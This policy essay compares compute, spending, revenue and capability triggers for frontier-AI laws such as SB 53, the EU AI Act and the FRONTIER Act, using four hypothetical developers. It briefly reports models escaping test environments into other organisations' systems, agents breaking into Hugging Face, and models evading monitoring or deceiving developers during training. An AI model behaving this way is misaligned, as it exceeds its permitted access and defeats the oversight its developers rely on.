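The AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models. It separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in the second group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument.

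The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the model's results on capability tests, its number of parameters, and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission may also raise or lower the threshold. B's 4×10^25 operations are four times the current threshold. If B had trained its model with 8×10^24 operations and obtained the same results on dangerous-capability tests, the Commission could still have designated the model.

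With a threshold this low, the method of counting compute can determine whether a model is covered. The Act's preamble counts all the compute spent on improving a model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data. Reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam used more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining, mostly to produce attempts at tasks. If the chips worked as efficiently as they did in pretraining, Beam's total is about 1.05×10^25 with the attempts, just over the European threshold, and 4.7×10^24 without them, less than half the threshold. The chips probably did less useful work while generating attempts, so the true total may be lower, but a company in this position would need legal advice to find out whether it had built a model with systemic risk.

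The Act's duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security apply to models with systemic risk, and they are the same for B as for D. The Act's allowances for small firms concern how they comply, and no provision excuses them from testing a model with systemic risk. The preamble calls for simplified routes that do not cost small companies too much, and it says that reporting under the code of practice should reflect differences in the size and capacity of participating companies. The code is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they meet the Act. Its safety chapter includes the same principle and gives relief from some reporting as an example.

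A would qualify for these allowances despite having spent $2 billion, unless a larger company owns a substantial share of it. The EU generally defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A has 40 staff and no turnover.

The Act's best-known concession to small firms, which limits their fines, does not apply to providers of general-purpose models. For most violations, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms it is whichever is lower. This concession covers only the fines set out in the same article. A separate article sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no exception for small firms.

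Under the lower-of rule, the maximum fine for a company with no turnover would be zero. Under the rule that does apply, A's maximum is €15 million, less than 1% of what it has spent. The same sum would be almost a fifth of B's budget, and D could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so B would be unlikely to pay the maximum for a first mistake. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

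The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would extend the concessions for small firms to companies with up to about 750 staff. It would also postpone the duties on high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring and are separate from the rules on general-purpose models. The proposal did not change the 10^25 presumption or the separate fines, so it would not have changed any of the four developers' positions.

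### The four developers under each instrument

In the table, "light" means incident reports and a transparency report at release. "Heavy" adds a safety framework and the other duties of the large tier. The FRONTIER Act row uses the July text.

| Law or bill | A: 40 staff, $2bn spent, no sales, 3×10^26 | B: 15 staff, $90m, 4×10^25 | C: 6 staff, $3m, adapts an open-weight model | D: 4,000 staff, $20bn revenue, 10^27 |
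|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Light, without the civil penalty | None | Probably none | Heavy |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | All duties | None | None | All duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Light | None | Probably none | Heavy |
| Illinois SB 315 | Light | None | Probably none | Heavy, with yearly audit |
| Great American AI Act draft | None, and state duties probably suspended | None | None | Heavy, with outside verification |
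| FRONTIER Act | Light, plus emergency orders | None | Unclear | Heavy, with audit and outside assessment |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Usually none | Systemic-risk duties |

A's column is the strangest. A has the second-largest training run of the four, but no American law now in force or about to take effect requires it to have a safety framework or an independent audit, because it has no sales. Of the American tests, only New York's abandoned spending test would have treated A as large, based on its budget. The European Act reaches the same result without considering money.

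How long A remains in the light tier depends on its plans. A company that plans to sell access to its model would cross the federal threshold within months of a successful launch and the states' threshold some time later. One that plans to keep its best model in-house until it has built something much stronger might never cross either. The American tiers therefore fit start-ups that sell access to their models better than those that keep their best models in-house.

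B's American cells are all "none" because its compute is under half the threshold of 10^26 operations. With the same model and $10 billion in annual sales, B would still have no obligations under SB 53, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed that threshold. B could pass it later, since the laws count further training on the same model. Another 6×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to the threshold, and any more would put B in the lower tier.

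European law covers B only if B puts its model on the European market. Publishing the weights for anyone to download or selling access to customers in Germany would do that. If B sold only to American companies and kept its service closed to Europeans, no law in the table would require anything of it, even though its model matches the frontier on tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Whose compute counts when a developer adapts a model

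The table's entries for C are qualified because C starts from another developer's model. C's whole budget would buy about 1.7×10^24 operations of further training. If C started from DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3×10^24 operations to train, the total would be about 5×10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. C is therefore outside the American laws today, whether or not the original model's training is counted.

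SB 53 is ambiguous when a company fine-tunes a model whose weights someone else has released. If company C fine-tunes a model trained on 1.2×10^26 operations, for example, the adapted model's total exceeds 10^26, but C contributed only about 1.4% of it. SB 53 includes in the total any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could be a rule about the model, in which case C has produced a frontier model and is a frontier developer, or a rule about the developer, in which case each company counts only its own operations.

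California's definition of a frontier developer supports the second reading. It requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and C has used a small fraction of that. The first reading would also require every student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model and posted the result online to give the state a transparency report and to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and courts usually try to avoid such results.

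But the second reading leaves a gap when two companies share the work. Suppose one trains a model on 9×10^25 operations and sells the weights to another, unrelated company, which continues the training with 9×10^25 more. The finished model has taken 1.8×10^26 operations, almost twice the threshold, but neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to produce a transparency report for it. The two could arrange this deliberately, although avoiding such light duties would hardly justify handing over half-trained weights.

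C's position is less certain under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's definition covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications", and it omits California's wording about how much compute the person has used. The quoted phrase could refer to the compute the entity itself used or to all the compute used to train the model. The summary from Trahan's office suggests the second reading, since it defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model whose total training compute passes the threshold. If C were covered, its duties would be light, but the maximum penalty for a single violation that continued for three days would be $3 million, which is everything C has.

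The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification", one of the kinds of change whose compute goes into the total. Those criteria might settle how to add up operations that two different companies performed, but the bill's definition of the term doesn't help with this, because it is based on how a developer deploys a model, with examples such as releasing the weights or adding a feature.

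Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations when the original is a model with systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way is responsible only for its own changes.

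This rule works well for the two companies that shared a training run. The buyer used 9×10^25 operations, as many as the whole of the original training, so it becomes the provider of a model far above the European threshold. The rule also does not cover the student.

For C, the rule's threshold rises with the strength of the model it starts from. To become the provider of a modified DeepSeek-V3, C would need about 1.1×10^24 operations, which is roughly a million chip-hours, or $2 million, and C could just afford that. It would then owe the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy, but only for its modification. To become the provider of a modified version of the 1.2×10^26 model, C would need 4×10^25 operations, as much as B's entire training run and more than ten times what C can pay for. Oddly, C would therefore have some duties if it heavily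 adapted the weaker model but none if it adapted the stronger one. The company that released the stronger model would keep its duties for the original, and nobody would owe any for C's version.

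## Which measure should trigger the duties

The European rule's odd result for C comes from counting operations, which is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Spending and revenue are even less direct because they describe the company, not the model. Capability tests measure the model directly, but someone has to run them first.

### The case for compute

The argument for a compute threshold combines three claims:

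1. Models trained with more compute are more capable, so a high total picks out the models that could be dangerous.
2. A developer can work out the total before release, and even before training starts, so the duties can begin before the model can do harm.
3. Large totals cost so much that the threshold spares small developers without a separate exemption.

The claim about cost depends on the claim about capability, because exempting developers who cannot afford a large training run is safe only if cheap models are harmless.

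### Compute as a guide to capability

Models trained with more compute are generally more capable than others built at the same time with similar methods, but no research ties 10^26 operations in particular to catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that most supporters of SB 1047 defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

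Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If the halving time is h months, then after t months:

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

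Biden's executive order set the 10^26 figure in October 2023, about 38 months ago. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that would have taken 10^26 operations when the order was issued now takes about 4×10^24, close to what Reflection used to pretrain Beam. The plausible range is 5×10^23 to 1.5×10^25. These figures extrapolate from an estimate that ends in 2023 and covers general language ability, not skill with pathogens or cyberattacks. The current rate may well be faster, because METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, although METR measured task performance, not the compute behind it. The 2026 legal article *Beyond FLOPs* predicts that efficiency gains will keep making FLOP thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals.

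Better algorithms alone do not let a small team catch up with a large one, because large developers use them too and keep some of them secret. D's largest run is 25 times the size of B's. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, closing that gap takes about three years, and by then D will have advanced too. But if a model needs a certain level of skill to help somebody make a weapon, B's model becomes dangerous when it reaches that level, however far ahead D is.

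Distillation lets a team build a more capable model than it could otherwise afford. Suppose a team trains a model with 20 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens generated by an open-weight model with 200 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 1.2×10^23 operations. Generating the tokens takes two operations per parameter per token on the larger model, or 4×10^23 in total. At Beam's pretraining speed and $2 per chip-hour, the whole job costs a little under $1 million, and somewhat more in practice because chips generate tokens less efficiently than they train. C could pay for that. The European preamble would count both the training and the token generation, while California's list of what to include does not mention synthetic data. Neither counts the compute used to train the larger model, which may be hundreds of times greater.

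The teacher also limits what distillation can achieve, since a student seldom performs much better than the model it copies. To copy a closed model, a team must buy its outputs. At $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $10 million, which B could raise but C could not. The seller may also cut the team off. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) says it wants large developers to be able to report such copying to the government and to each other.

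Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They reported in mid-2025 that, by industry estimates, training after the first run took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute. For Beam, a year later, reinforcement learning took more than two-thirds of the chip-hours. SB 53 partly meets the objection by counting the operations used in this later training, but it gives every operation the same weight, although some teach a model more than others. A reinforcement learning stage as large as Reflection's would cost $14 million to $28 million at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. C could afford about a fifth of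 that at the lowest price, which might be enough to improve a model on one kind of task.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work for longer. o1 gave better answers when it had more time to think, and several models can split a hard task between them. The American thresholds don't count this compute, which is expensive to provide for a popular product but cheap for a few hard problems. For example, $100,000 rents 50,000 chip-hours at $2 each. If the chips work at a tenth of their training speed, a model of Beam's size can write about 150 billion tokens. A million customers who each used 100,000 tokens a day would use them up in a day and a half, but somebody planning a cyberattack could use them all on one target. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn lawmakers not to assume that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just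 because each took less compute to train.

Adapting an open-weight model, as C does, is the cheapest route. C can remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning and add skill in one area, but it cannot cheaply make a model far more capable than the best one anyone has released.

A team with a few million dollars can distil, adapt, and run a model for a very long time on a few problems. Building a general model near the frontier without borrowing from anyone else's still costs far more, probably hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute therefore remains a fair guide to which developers can push the frontier forward, but a poor one to who can do damage with abilities that already exist.

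### Counting operations before release

The claim that developers can measure compute in advance is more convincing. They plan large runs months ahead, so they know roughly how many operations a run will take, and none of the other measures can be known that early.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several ways the compute count could go wrong. Lawmakers must decide whether to include the compute that generated synthetic data, work lost in a crash, and experiments that added nothing to the model. If models start to learn continuously while customers use them, counting all of that use would make the total nearly meaningless. A covered model might also discover a more efficient design that lets its developer train a successor below the threshold. States could settle these points differently, so the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another. A developer near the threshold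 would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept it below.

These drafting problems are real, but most are small compared with the changing relationship between compute and capability. Beam's compute total varies by a factor of about two, depending on whether one counts the attempts from reinforcement learning. The compute needed for a given ability has probably fallen by much more than that since 2023. Counting rules therefore matter for cases near the threshold, while algorithmic progress affects whether the threshold is in the right place.

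Outsiders can also check compute without the developer's cooperation. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and CSIS notes that California's failed SB 1047 placed obligations on compute providers as well as developers. Even at the peak speed of Reflection's chips, 10^26 operations take about 12 million chip-hours, so a developer that rented fewer than that could not have reached the threshold. An inspector could quickly clear most small companies by checking their cloud invoices. Developers that own their chips are harder to check, but few small teams own theirs.

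### What the price of compute screens out

Training with 10^26 operations costs at least $139 million, so a compute threshold set there currently exempts nearly all small developers. It may not do so for long. If the price of an operation halved every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $35 million in five years. After critics of SB 1047 raised this problem, legislators added a second condition, that the model's training compute must have cost at least $100 million. Without such a condition, a fixed compute threshold eventually covers ordinary companies whose models are far from the frontier.

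Developer A has 40 staff and easily exceeds the compute threshold. That counts in favour of using compute to trigger the duties, because A's model is about as capable as Developer D's and a threshold on operations treats the two alike.

### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. At the prices above, a training run of that size costs $14 million to $36 million, less than Arcee had raised by the time it trained Trinity Large. But the framework recommends covering developers that exceed this threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same criteria and says the rules should apply only to companies that meet them. An earlier Anthropic proposal set financial cutoffs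 of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

In August, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

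On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks responded the next day in an X post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as it stood it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Amodei had appealed again for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, and that richer companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

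Neither report mentions the revenue or spending test in Anthropic's framework, and that test matters a great deal here. B has four times the necessary compute, but its revenue and spending are both far too low. Thinking Machines' Inkling is just over the compute threshold, yet the rules would cover the company only if it multiplied its sales or spent more than $1 billion in a year, which is half the money it has raised. Reflection fits Sacks's charge better. Its rent on the SpaceX campus alone is $1.8 billion a year, so it could meet the spending test with hardly any sales and a model near the bottom of its class, although Beam reaches 10^25 only on the broadest count of its compute.

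The charge is stronger over a longer period. As training gets cheaper, a company that earns $500 million a year from AI software could cross 10^25 with a modest model of its own and owe the same duties as D. That company would not be at the frontier, although it would hardly be a start-up in need of protection.

All of this depends on whether the draft bill kept the money test. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that it kept the test. If it kept only the compute threshold, Sacks was right about B and Thinking Machines, and Arcee might be one or two models away from crossing it.

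Cimino's reply, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), dealt largely with critics from the other side. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, had called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

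Sacks compares the compute threshold of 10^25 operations with the leading models of the day. Anthropic says it based its thresholds on the compute needed to train a potentially dangerous model, and it warns that this amount may fall. Both could be right, since a model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a run of 10^25 operations would match today's 10^27 models in about four and a half years. If the halving takes four months, that would happen in a little over two years.

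### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus the rules on the company and let its spending trigger the duties. Rules about individual models would miss some of the risks they worry about. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire somebody who sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also have one model that is a skilled agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the danger might come from using them together.

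Supporters of a spending threshold compare AI with finance, where regulators often supervise the firm because its products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can work product by product because drug development is slow and a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. Frontier companies also change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

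Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They call the figure illustrative. A company might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below it, but courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such an attempt would be obvious because so few firms could plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

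They do not claim to have solved the problem of small but dangerous developers. They accept that a spending trigger may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think it would still be necessary, because the leading firms would pose risks of their own, such as models that deceive their developers during training. They write that they have no "very good answer" for the other developers. A second set of entity-based rules could work if only a manageable number of smaller firms built the risky systems, though they doubt that this would last. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, partly with frontier models.

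This answer is candid, but it might leave out A, whose spending fits the paper's description of frontier development as the work of five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A spent $2 billion over three years, an average of about $670 million a year, so it would be covered only if its big run pushed one year's spending past $1 billion. It could avoid that by spreading the run over two calendar years. B and C would never come close to $1 billion.

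The examples about stolen methods and saboteurs don't support a spending threshold either. A 40-person company has training methods worth stealing, and a saboteur might do more damage there because fewer colleagues would notice. The examples are good reasons for company-wide duties, including duties on how a company vets staff and protects its secrets, but a law can impose these on any developer that trains a large enough model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this combination a sensible intermediate step. One version they mention would apply to any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations or with $100 million of compute. It would cover developer A but narrowly exclude developer B, with $90 million in total.

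### What revenue tracks

A company's revenue is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford a compliance department, and a rough guide to how many people would suffer if its service failed. Revenue is also easy to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors.

A developer's revenue is weak evidence of whether its model could help somebody kill fifty people. An open-weight model that millions download for free brings in no revenue, and neither does a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Revenue also comes too late to trigger duties intended to make a release safe, because a company earns it only after the release.

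The result also depends on which revenue counts. California's test uses all gross revenue, so it would treat a bank with one frontier model as large. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. That would exempt the bank, but accountants would have to decide how much of a phone company's income comes from the AI features in its phones.

### Capability tests

A test of dangerous capabilities is the only trigger that measures the hazard directly. It would cover B, whose model matches the frontier on such tests, and it might cover C. But someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. If the law requires tests only from covered developers, B has no duty to run the test that would bring it under the law.

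Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a trigger based on dangerous abilities could give developers a reason not to look for them or to publish what they found. They add that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that abilities may emerge in the middle of training, when they are hardest to assess. Test results also depend on the tester's effort, because models do better with more time and better tools. A tester who gives a model an hour may miss a serious problem that one who gives it a week would find. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers drafted it cautiously.

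An early version of SB 1047 tried to avoid the circularity. The essay *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes a rule that covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if their developers could expect them to match what models trained with that many could do in 2024. Because that level of ability was fixed, the rule would still have applied as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach it. A developer could also claim an exemption by determining that its model could not cause massive harm and explaining why to a new state office.

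The rule would probably have covered B, which set out to match much larger models. But it relied on B's own forecast, and a developer has an obvious interest in keeping its forecasts low. General benchmarks would expose a badly wrong forecast after release, but a forecast about a narrow skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, would be much harder to challenge.

A mandatory test would remove developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, but lawmakers would still need another measure to decide which developers must test. Anthropic's framework leaves a capability threshold for later, when dangerous models may need less compute.

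### The triggers side by side

| Trigger | Dangerous small teams it misses | Harmless developers it burdens | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | B, C | Few now, more as compute gets cheaper | Good, except near the line |
| More than 10^25 operations | C | Mid-sized model builders, and soon start-ups with a few tens of millions of dollars | Good, except near the line |
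| More than $1 billion of AI spending a year | B, C, and A in most years | Heavy spenders with weak models | Fair; chips that an investor supplies may not appear |
| More than $500 million of revenue a year | A, B, C | Large firms in other industries | Best |
| Results on dangerous-capability tests | None, if somebody tests every model | Everyone who must test | Worst |

Most laws and bills combine triggers, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. A law that requires compute *and* money misses every team that either test would miss, as California's upper tier misses A. A law that requires compute *or* money burdens every company that either test would burden unnecessarily. Lawmakers have mostly chosen "and", which protects harmless companies but misses teams like A.

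Compute looks like the best single measure for deciding which developers a regulator should hear from. It is the only measure a developer knows before the model exists, and an outsider can check it easily. A threshold of 10^25 operations would also cover B. Compute is a weak basis for judging how dangerous a particular model is, which requires testing. It also cannot show whether a company could afford an audit, but a figure in dollars could fairly be used for that.

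None of the measures handles C well. C's abilities come mostly from a model that someone else trained and released, so a trigger based on C's own compute, spending or revenue will register almost nothing. Testing would find the danger, but there may be thousands of teams like C, and it would cost less to test the original model before its developer publishes the weights.

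## What each duty requires of an organisation

If a legislature chose a trigger that covered A, B and C as well as D, all four would owe the same duties. But most of those duties reduce risk only if the organisation has a particular feature. A safety framework needs somebody who can say no to the people building the model. Board oversight needs directors who do not also run the company. An anonymous channel needs enough staff that a report could plausibly have come from several people. Incident reporting needs somebody to notice the incident, protecting the weights needs security specialists, and an auditor needs records to inspect.

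D has all of these. In the table, "works" means a duty does about as much good as it would at D. "Works if bought in" means the company would have to pay outsiders for something D has in-house. "Formality" means the company could comply without reducing risk much.

| Duty | A: 40 staff | B: 15 staff | C: 6 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Works | Works | Works |
| Safety framework | Works | Works if bought in | Mostly a formality |
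| Board oversight | Works if bought in | Works if bought in | Formality |
| Anonymous internal reports | Works in part | Formality | Formality |
| Incident reports | Works | Works if bought in | Works if bought in, except for open weights |
| Protecting the weights | Works if bought in | Works if bought in, though probably not against a state | Little to protect |
| Independent audit | Works | Works | Works, with thin records |

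The transparency report is the easy case, because one person can write it and readers outside the company do the checking.

### The White House commitment

The agreement that six companies reached with the White House on 29 September 2026 is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

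1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

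The accord's wording covers any company that trains and deploys frontier models, but only very large ones signed it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies already took some of the accord's steps or had promised to, and quoted a line from it suggesting that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If the steps became law, a small developer could owe duties that suited the first six signatories.

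The companies have since agreed on dates. According to Stan, each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

C could meet the December deadlines without much trouble by naming one of its six people as the internal team, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing a timetable. But the four layers only work if different people fill them. If two of C's staff manage the company, one runs the controls and one checks them, two remain to build the model. In practice the checker would also help build it, so she would often check her own code. B could assign one person to run the controls and another to check them, which would take 13% of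 its staff. A could assign two people to each job and use 10% of its staff.

The board committee is harder for a small company to imitate than the internal team. It works if the directors can find out what managers would prefer not to tell them, and can replace managers who ignore them. A's investors have probably taken board seats in return for their $2 billion. They do not manage the company, but they gain if it releases its model early. A and B could each add two or three directors with no shares, since experienced directors work part-time and sit on several boards. C's founders probably hold all the votes, so they could remove any director who opposed them.

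Founder control is also common at large companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord for Meta, has long held a majority of its votes. Directors do have one advantage at a small company. A director of B can talk to all 15 staff in a single visit, whereas a director of D sees mostly what its managers put in the committee's papers.

### Refusing, and reporting in private

A safety framework works only if someone later checks a model's test results against it. This takes judgement, because test results are seldom clear-cut, and the person doing it should not be someone whose year of work depends on the result.

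A could manage this. Five of its 40 staff could run the tests under a head who reports to the chief executive rather than the head of research. B might have one tester, who would probably also help to train the model because nobody else was free. It could hire outside evaluators to run the tests, with a contract that required their agreement before a release. Otherwise they could only advise. At C, the people who wrote the framework would also run the tests and make the decision. Publishing the framework would still do some good if outsiders learned the test results, because they could then see whether C had broken its word.

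Employing people to raise objections does not guarantee that managers will listen. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months after the break-in, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The company had safety staff both times, but its leaders acted on the warnings only the second time.

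Small teams can respond faster. An engineer at C who sees an alarming test result can tell both founders directly, and they can stop the training run that afternoon. At D the same result might pass through several managers, each with a reason to soften it. C's founders are also likely to understand the result, because they helped to build the model. But they face a stronger temptation to release the model anyway, because C may have nothing else to sell, while D can rely on sales of its other products. Any C staff who own shares would also lose money if the model were held back.

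If the founders refuse to listen, an employee may want to complain anonymously. This was impossible for the two safety staff in the six-person company. At a larger company, anonymity depends on how many people knew the reported fact, which can be far fewer than the number of employees. If five people at A run the safety tests, any of them could plausibly have made a complaint about a hidden result. At B, only one or two people could have. If only four people at D know about a secret project, they have less anonymity than A's testers.

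A company can hire a law firm to receive complaints, remove details that would identify the writer, and decide who should see each complaint. This gives staff someone else to complain to when the complaint is about the only two people who could otherwise receive it. But the smaller the company, the more detail the lawyer must remove, and a complaint about B's tests may be too vague to act on once it is safe to pass on. B's staff would do better to use their legal right to go to the Attorney General.

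### Noticing an incident

Writing an incident report takes an hour or two, and a small company may do it faster than a large one because fewer lawyers have to approve the text. Noticing that there is something to report is harder. California's deadlines run from the discovery of an incident, so a developer does not miss a deadline if it fails to discover the incident.

Large companies have found such incidents in their own testing. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta made similar disclosures. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the government's AI task force has told laboratories to report incidents.

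To find cases like these, a developer has to record what its models do, run software that flags suspicious behaviour, and have people review what it flags. Keeping one person on duty at all hours would occupy about a tenth of A's staff and 70% of C's. B and C would have to rely on alarms that wake whoever is on call, and each person at C would be on call one week in six. Reflection AI recovered from most of its machine failures automatically, but software can easily recognise a crashed machine, while a model that has found a way around its monitoring may not set off an alarm.

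A small team can buy part of this service. Companies that rent out chips already watch for intruders on their machines, and outside firms could review the records of a model's behaviour. A team that runs only a few experiments at a time also has less to watch, and its staff may remember what each one was meant to do.

None of this helps once a developer has published its weights. If C releases its adapted model for anyone to download, it will have no record of what users do with it and will hear about a serious misuse from the police or the newspapers. The same would be true of D if it published a model, so the problem comes from the form of release and has little to do with size.

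### Guarding the weights

Fewer people can leak the weights of a small team's model. If each person with access has a probability p of leaking them in a year, through bribery, trickery or a stolen password, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n people is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 200, an invented figure, and everybody at the small companies has access, the chance of a leak in a year is 3% at C, 7% at B and 18% at A. If D lets 400 of its 4,000 staff reach the weights, its chance is 87%. D could lower that chance by restricting access, as any company with weights worth stealing should.

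The calculation makes small teams look safer than they are because it wrongly treats p as the same everywhere. An intelligence service that wants a model with B's dangerous capabilities might spend as much on B as on D, which would be about 27 times as much per person because B has 15 people and D has 400. B's staff also tend to have wider access than D's. D has separate groups managing passwords and storage, but B may have a single engineer who does both, and a thief who stole her password could copy the weights and delete the evidence.

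B can get some protection by renting machines from a large cloud company, whose security staff probably far outnumber B's employees. But the cloud company's employees might then leak the weights too, and the company can't stop an authorised engineer at B from copying them to her laptop. To prevent that, B needs a rule that two people must approve any copy. Two people are enough for this rule to work, provided that neither simply approves whatever the other asks.

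A is better placed because it can afford several full-time security engineers, though it would still depend on its cloud provider. C has little to guard because anyone can already download the model it started from. A thief would gain only C's changes, which matter if they make the model unusually good at, for example, attacking computer systems.

### What outside scrutiny takes

An audit keeps more of its value in a small team than any other duty except the transparency report, because the auditor comes from outside. How much work it takes depends on what the auditor checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing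 power, governance records and interviews with staff.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the top level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as the starting point for frontier AI in general. It suggests that the leading developers should soon aim for level 2, which gives auditors deeper access and depends less on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

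This scheme's definition of frontier AI does not exempt companies with few staff or low sales. It covers general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. A start-up like A, with a model at or near the frontier, would therefore be expected to aim for level 2. C would need a level 1 audit if it adapted an open-weight model less than a year behind the best and the adapted version was also less than a year behind. The scheme could therefore cover a great many teams of C's size.

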